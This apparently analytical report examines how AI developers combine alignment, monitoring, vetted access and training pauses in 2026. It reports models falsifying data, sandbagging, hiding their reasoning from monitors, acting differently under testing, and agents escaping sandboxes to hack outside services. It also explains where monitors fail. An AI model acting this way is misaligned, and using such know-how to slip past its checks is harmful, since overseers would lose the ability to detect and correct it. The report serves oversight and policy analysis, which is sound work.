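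Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned about half the time that it might be in a test, so Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence of good alignment. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a similar caution that observing no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

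### Could either one do the job alone?

OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever against unauthorised action and adds, "There is no substitute for this." The monitor's limits support that claim. It runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each action in advance, so Astra could delete a database before the monitor stopped it. OpenAI also leaves the monitor off one of its programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the work. In these cases, safety depends much more on the model not attempting the harmful act.

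Monitoring can also miss sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, for example to appear less capable on a test. A wrong answer looks much the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to get it wrong. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on programming tasks and ran the first stage of its production monitor on the results. The monitor flagged fewer than half of the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection. It flagged almost no cases on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects.

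Training can't show a model what the same person asked from another account, and it can't prepare the model for every jailbreak. Developers also can't tell from training alone how the model will behave on tasks that nobody thought to test. OpenAI hopes to find out by checking the model's work in use, and it considers this visibility the main value of its misalignment monitor. The company is right that monitoring can't replace alignment, but the evidence that alignment doesn't remove the need for monitoring is almost as strong.

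OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards". Alignment and monitoring are substitutes for preventing a single harmful act, but they can reinforce each other from one model to the next. This happens when the monitor finds failures and the company changes its training to prevent them, provided the training doesn't also teach the next model to avoid the monitor.

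### How training can spoil the monitor

Reasoning models write out working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These notes are useful to a monitor because they can show an intention that isn't apparent from the model's actions.

A model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might write in its notes that the tests are too hard and that it will alter them, and then do so. If a grader reads the notes and lowers the reward, the model can earn more next time either by leaving the tests alone or by altering them without mentioning it in the notes. If the grader can't tell the two apart, training may reinforce either habit. A developer that sees notes that no longer mention altering tests might then conclude that its model has improved when the model has only become harder to monitor.

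OpenAI tries to avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that set the reward. In safe-completion training, both graders received only the prompt and the final answer. Training still shapes the reasoning somewhat, because at an earlier stage the model imitates examples that include reasoning about OpenAI's policies. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its reasoning.

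In OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than one that read only GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence. A monitor that saw everything also did worse overall with Astra, but one that saw only actions did better. Other tests measured whether Astra could mislead a monitor if it tried.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
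|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor caught, after instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

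In one of OpenAI's examples, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote notes about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the question anyway. The times in the table are how long the maths problems would take a person. AISI warns that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training.

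Most of these tests measure what Astra can do when told to hide its reasoning. Another came closer to measuring what it does unprompted. OpenAI told Astra to attack the bait from its earlier security test and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote far less reasoning, and at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none during some successful attacks. The monitor that read only the reasoning had caught every attack when Astra wasn't told about it, but now missed some. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

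When OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while doing a programming job, a monitor with access to everything always noticed. Astra apparently can't disguise long reasoning as something else, so a harmful plan that needs long reasoning would probably leave traces. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family, followed instructions about its reasoning in only 23.2% of the medium-length cases and did not try to evade the monitor in the bait test. So the decline isn't uniform across the family, although this may be partly because GPT-6 Sol is less capable.

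OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The company is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, doubts OpenAI's claim that a new technique called recurrent depth had little or nothing to do with the loss of informative reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the architecture, and right that graders didn't see the reasoning, then hiding it from them wasn't enough to keep it informative.

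This also makes Astra's better alignment scores harder to trust. In the replay of staff coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so flags could have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the judge could see less. The LessWrong commentary calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. But AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none. Hidden reasoning also can't explain why Astra left the bait alone when nobody had told it to attack, because that test measured actions.

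If its models keep getting harder to monitor at the current rate, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for other ways to monitor the models, including through their internal activity, and for training that encourages openness without teaching concealment. The company says it won't let monitorability fall below some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations.

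## When is restricting access used in place of refusals?

An AI developer can check who is asking instead of refusing everyone when a request for a working attack on a program could come from the program's own engineers or from a criminal gang. Developers do this mostly in cybersecurity and biology, where much of the legitimate work could cause harm if malicious people did it.

### One model in two forms

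On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic considers this much better for the user than an outright refusal. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8.

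The biology and chemistry checks were especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions, but Fable 5 handed off most requests in both fields. One reason was that the new models had outperformed specialised software at predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

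Approved cyber partners used Mythos 5 without the cyber checks. The version with those checks is the same model, so the difference presumably lies in the classifiers, which Anthropic can switch off for one customer and leave on for another. Any refusals that Anthropic trained into the model would then remain in both versions. The exemptions also depend on the customer's work. Anthropic planned to give biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry checks but with the cyber checks.

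A later test shows how far vetting users can replace blocking requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each of ten multistage hacking challenges five times at each level of access.

| Level of access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
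| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The Red Team success rate was 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that this is effectively the same as the 67.6% the model achieves with no safeguards. For this kind of work, the classifiers gave no protection against a Red Team user, so safety depended on how well Anthropic chose whom to approve, which the test didn't measure.

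### From Glasswing to a public version

Anthropic had first restricted access to a model without releasing a public version. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, because it could not yet reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

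According to a summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, probes monitored approved partners' exchanges with the model for misuse but did not block any.

In early June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic raised the number of organisations with access to Mythos to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). CyberScoop reported at the time that the company would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards.

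Anthropic justified the change by citing its new classifiers. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. Another partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. The public release therefore depended on monitoring as well as blocking.

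### Why vetting still needs good blocks

The invented example of 10,000 harmful attempts shows why the public version was the harder decision. Suppose only the restricted version exists, and vetting keeps out 99% of the attempts, either by rejecting people or by deterring them from applying. If approved users face no blocks, the remaining 100 attempts succeed.

Now the developer adds a public version whose classifiers stop a share b of the attempts made on it. All 9,900 attempts that vetting kept out can move there. If b is 90%, 990 of them succeed, bringing the total to 1,090. An attacker fails only if the developer both denies approval and blocks the public request, so the two measures together stop 10,000·v·b attempts, the same form as for the alarm and response.

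Vetting and blocking are substitutes for a single customer, because Anthropic can relax the blocks once it trusts the customer. They are complements for the release as a whole, because vetting achieves little if the public model helps the criminals it rejects, and blocking achieves little if criminals can easily get approved. In the example, improving the classifiers from 90% to 99% cuts the successes from 1,090 to 199. Improving the vetting from 99% to 99.9% cuts them only to 1,009, because most of the successes come through the public version.

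### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI offered it to the public with standard safeguards and to verified defenders with more precise ones. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised offensive testing. The programme now has two levels: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red, for work such as developing exploits and testing systems by breaking into them. Red customers can also use specialised cyber models, so OpenAI sometimes gives trusted users a different model as well as looser safeguards.

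Astra's first testers with full cyber access were people and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that they included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue only once it was confident that it had calibrated the model properly.

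By late November 2026 that extension was still limited. OpenAI gave Blue users reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. Other Blue users kept the standard safeguards on Astra but got reduced refusals on the less capable GPT-6 Sol. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also required Red approval. OpenAI evidently requires more vetting in place of refusals when a model is more dangerous.

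OpenAI also uses what it knows about an account to tighten its safeguards. It makes Astra refuse more requests from higher-risk accounts and gives its monitors more context to search for abuse by those accounts. OpenAI can therefore add refusals for suspicious users without imposing them on everyone else.

### Who qualifies, and which safeguards remain

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access. Since October 2026, these have covered the strongest Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the checks for organisations, and individuals have separate rules.

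| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, secure login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, staff background checks, controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
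| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, and a physical security key for individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, single sign-on | Exploit development, with fewer refusals on Astra |

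A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may still turn down a technically qualified organisation if someone could divert its access or force it to hand that access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

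The biology programmes use similar checks. OpenAI asks life scientists to show that their research fits their institution's mission. It also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before giving it a less restricted service through the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

Approval removes only some of the safeguards. At every access level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its classifiers still block, in real time, attempts by Red Team users to deploy ransomware. OpenAI keeps Daybreak off until an administrator enables it, and users of its coding app must also turn it on there. Even then, the model may refuse some higher-risk work. OpenAI also forbids customers from passing Daybreak access on to their own customers.

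Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. This monitoring probably matters more for Red Team users than for the public, whose attempts at the same work would usually be blocked. The identity checks also make it harder for banned users to return.

### Where vetting stops working

Vetting establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A thief who took over a Red Team account could have attempted all 50 runs in Anthropic's test without being blocked. To guard against such takeovers, OpenAI replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys for individual Daybreak users and disables account recovery by email or text message. Anthropic is phasing out API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, for a similar reason, since anyone who copies a key can use it.

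An insider at an approved organisation could misuse its access without stealing anything. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could do this, and background checks may exclude some of them. But Anthropic asks applicants to attest that these controls are in place, so part of the vetting depends on their honesty. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on one of Anthropic's business plans it applies automatically to everyone in the organisation.

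A model can also exceed an honest user's instructions. A penetration tester might give an agent one company to attack and find that it has broken into another. Lifting the classifiers could make this more likely, because a block on exploits can stop an attack whether the user requested it or the model initiated it. OpenAI believes its customer safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which is consistent with this. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to control outgoing network connections, which should limit the damage from both kinds of attack, but approving the user does not make the model more obedient.

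### Open weights

All these arrangements depend on the model running on computers the developer or a partner controls, so they fail for published weights, just as monitoring and bans fail for stolen ones. Vetting people before they download the weights helps only until one of them shares a copy. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly within about a week.

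When the US government intervened in June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to decide before release whether the model's abilities are safe for anyone to use, including abilities it hasn't found yet.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and disinformation. It published the weights of four versions of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface that controls what they can do with it. The trusted access programmes apply this idea with different rules for different users.

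Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of its abilities by training competing models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and it warns that others could release such models without adequate safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers therefore screen for distillation as well as hacking and bioweapons.

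### Who decides which defenders get in?

Selective access lets AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which then had no formal application programme. Anthropic has since published criteria and aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Applicants now know what evidence to provide, but the company still decides whether it is good enough. The US government also helps review applications for Specialized Access, which may worry organisations in other countries.

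Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from hacking abilities they consider too dangerous for the public. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, but OpenAI says a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at launch, so customers didn't pay more for fewer restrictions. It had also committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing participants. Neither company's policy rules out favouring an important customer in a close case, and outsiders can't easily check whether this happens without knowing who applied and who was turned away.

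Defenders outside the programmes complain that safeguards slow their work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into the safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April. He argued that AI agents greatly speed up the work of red teams, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. A tester without access therefore loses time, while an attacker using another tool may not. Independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but neither company lets individuals apply for the level that covers offensive tests.

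Anthropic lets some of those left out use the model but restricts what it outputs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and a person must approve every fix. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so this approach's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own. The approach also does little for penetration testers, who must show that an attack works.

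### How long does a head start last?

If other developers soon offer the same abilities, restricting one model can only delay the spread of those abilities. Anthropic expected this when it announced Glasswing, and it presented the restriction as a chance for defenders to fix flaws first. Less than five months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's ordinary models also caught up with the line it had kept for approved users. In the results published with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on the hacking benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which belongs to the restricted line. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public versions of its latest models, including Opus 5.5, now block most cyber work. Six months earlier, the company had instead withheld one exceptional model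 from the public.

The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers find them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches. Both figures are probably too low, since the partner data came from only 33 organisations, but the gap suggests that defenders fix flaws much more slowly than they find them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and offered open-source projects free scans and proposed patches.

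## When do developers pause, and can other safeguards take a pause's place?

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before everyone can look for them, while a pause gives the developer time but requires it to stop work it would like to continue. Anthropic had a rule for more than two years that could force it to pause. It dropped the rule in February 2026, but both it and OpenAI paused parts of their work several times later that year.

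### The pause clause and its replacement

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sums up the original commitment as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk below an acceptable level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this meant Anthropic would have to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, regardless of what rivals were doing.

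Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Of the stricter set, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay survives only in an appendix, and only for "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It applies in two situations:

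- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

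If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps these terms but revises the threshold that "highly capable" is meant to reflect. If AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but overall progress was steady or slowing, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it expects that a steady trend will probably continue rather than accelerate. This revision may already matter. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. That would have been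 close to the threshold as Anthropic worded it in April, but since July the threshold also depends on whether overall progress is speeding up.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

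The first premise is more convincing for misuse than for unauthorised action. A criminal who can't get help from one model may get it from another equally capable model, so one developer's restraint may achieve little. But if a developer's own agents are about to break out of a test and attack someone, stopping the test prevents that attack whatever its competitors are doing. Anthropic could correctly reply that its policy is about catastrophes, and that a careless rival could cause one just as easily, but a developer that stops its own dangerous work still prevents the harm that work would have caused.

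The second premise is that a developer that pauses loses its influence. Anthropic hopes to influence others through a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure spreads them. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can influence others this way from second place, and that by racing to build more powerful models, Anthropic leads others to race too. Distillation strengthens this objection, because holding back a new Claude also slows any rivals that train on its answers.

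A pause of a few weeks could plausibly leave a developer in second place, but Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer one. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to wait for such safeguards might wait for years and end up with no frontier models on which to do safety research.

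Even if both premises are right, it follows only that a lone pause can sometimes do harm. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and made an exception for cases where careless rivals were about to overtake it. It chose the opposite default, with no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so it will probably fall back on the default in many cases.

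Anthropic's best defence of that choice is that the evidence about its own models is also unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In unclear cases the company has added the next level's safeguards as a precaution. That is reasonable when the safeguards exist, but if they don't, the same precaution means pausing on weak evidence, perhaps for a long time.

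### Does a promise that yields to competition bind?

An obvious objection to the new terms is that a promise to pause should withstand competition. The clause about having a lead is especially weak because a pause uses up the lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it can delay for about three months before the clause stops applying. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The other clause requires strong evidence about all competitors with such models, so one careless rival would release Anthropic from it.

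The old promise didn't bind Anthropic very tightly either, since the company wrote it and could rewrite it. Anthropic also says it could have technically kept the promise by defining the safeguards for later models loosely enough to meet easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Admitting that it might not pause was more honest than loosening the definitions would have been, and it gives outsiders a better idea of what the company will do.

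But a promise that a company can revoke may still affect how its staff behave. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, because it treated these safeguards as requirements for launching a model. If so, the threat of a pause and the classifiers were complements, even though the company met the requirement without pausing. The new policy relies more on public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A team with a launch date may find these easier to put off. The change could also affect other companies, because frameworks of this kind have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI points out.

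The new policy allows Anthropic to pause even when it has no duty to. In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Most of the pauses that followed, at both companies, were voluntary.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a controlled environment with no direct internet access. Its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said one of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The company deactivated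 and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it.

OpenAI also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that let them execute code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests before starting its largest planned run. After that run began, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

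Anthropic's summer pause covered both its higher-risk training environments and cyber evaluations by outside firms. OpenAI's September pause covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models. The table compares these pauses with the release OpenAI shelved in September and the training Anthropic postponed in November.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | What continued | Condition for resuming |
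|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Hugging Face intrusion and signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Smaller runs and tests, after the first two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude's three intrusions | Other training | Real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes |
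| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model's internet access | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour and researchers' concerns | Use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra | A better balance between ability and unauthorised behaviour |
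| Anthropic, November | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks | No incident | Smaller-scale research | Satisfactory progress on security |

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up some services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training before it restarted.

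There is little outside evidence that OpenAI was ready to restart. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

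Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the weights harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reports, and postponed full internal use of one of them.

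This is a short version of the lone pause that version 3.0 warned about, though Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic has more people working on safety during the delay than before it, so a developer can evidently stop its main training for a few weeks and still do safety research. It's much less clear that a developer could do both for a year while rivals pulled ahead and customers left.

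### What the time was for

In nearly every case, the developer used the pause to build another safeguard. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of frontier models and the biggest reinforcement learning runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company then extended monitoring to more of the other work that involves tools and hardened the environments in which its models run. Anthropic did much the same after its own incidents.

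A pause by itself may not reduce the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a training run takes 20 weeks, and the model tries to break out once every ten weeks on average. With a monitor that stops half of these attempts, an average of one succeeds. If the developer pauses for two weeks, changes nothing and restarts, the average is still one, because all 20 weeks of training remain. If it uses the two weeks to install a monitor that stops 90% of attempts, the average falls to 0.2.

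The developer could also install the better monitor without stopping the run. If this still took two weeks, the average number of successes would be 0.28, so the monitor would account for 0.72 of the total reduction of 0.8 and the pause for only 0.08. But engineers who have to keep a training run going may take longer. If they needed eight weeks, the average would be 0.52, and the pause would account for 0.32 of the reduction.

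| What the developer does | Average number of successful break-outs |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weak monitor, with or without a pause | 1 |
| Installs the better monitor over eight weeks while training continues | 0.52 |
| Installs the better monitor over two weeks while training continues | 0.28 |
| Pauses for two weeks to install the better monitor | 0.2 |

This calculation probably understates the value of pausing. It assumes the model is equally dangerous throughout the run, but models usually become more capable as they train. It also counts every break-out as equally bad. If one could be catastrophic, even a reduction of 0.08 might be worth two weeks.

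Monitoring and pausing are substitutes at any given moment, because the better the monitor, the less risk a developer avoids by pausing. Over a longer period they can be complements, because a pause is more useful when the developer has a better monitor to install. OpenAI's handling of the model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub shows both. Pausing use of the model at first made up for the lack of a suitable monitor, and a new monitor later allowed OpenAI to end the pause.

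Monitoring could not have replaced Anthropic's November delay in the same way. One of the delay's main purposes was to protect the next model's weights from theft, and a developer can't monitor a copy that somebody else is running. The company could have begun pretraining while it improved its security, but it would then have produced valuable weights before it had finished building the protection for them.

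### The release that OpenAI shelved

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as a pause to build monitoring. KTVU reports that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September and that its own researchers had voiced safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI already had a misalignment monitor for Astra, and could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with it if monitoring could fully replace a delay.

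OpenAI withheld the model when its alignment was poor, so it evidently didn't think the monitor was enough, perhaps because the monitor can respond too late to prevent a harmful act. Late responses may be tolerable if the model rarely tries anything forbidden. If it tries often, the monitor will miss more forbidden acts and interrupt much more of the customers' work, so the monitor depends on good alignment.

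OpenAI may still have used the delay for another safety measure, retraining the model. By late November its rules for trusted users covered a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If this is a retrained version of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI used the delay to fix the model's behaviour, much as it had used the summer pause to fix its monitoring. If OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and built a different model, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra instead of making it safe. The version numbers don't show which happened.

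### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would avoid the main problem with a lone pause, because no participant would fall behind the others. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause alone and, seven months later, call for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Some AI researchers, including Anthropic employees, had been warning that systems able to improve themselves could escape human control.

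Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the essay's three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of AI together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In November Amodei went further and asked for laws, arguing that voluntary measures were insufficient because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

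Under Amodei's November proposal, a regulator could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. The proposal would not limit how much computing power a developer may use. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay suggests no values for them. But Anthropic rewrote its own policy partly because capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. An agency could compel developers to share evidence and would have less reason than a company to favour a quick launch, but it would still struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By the time it finished a long study, developers might have built a stronger model.

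A second proposal, which is easier to check, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human involvement. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If UNN is right, this supports Amodei's claim that companies will do less alone than they would accept as a rule for everyone.

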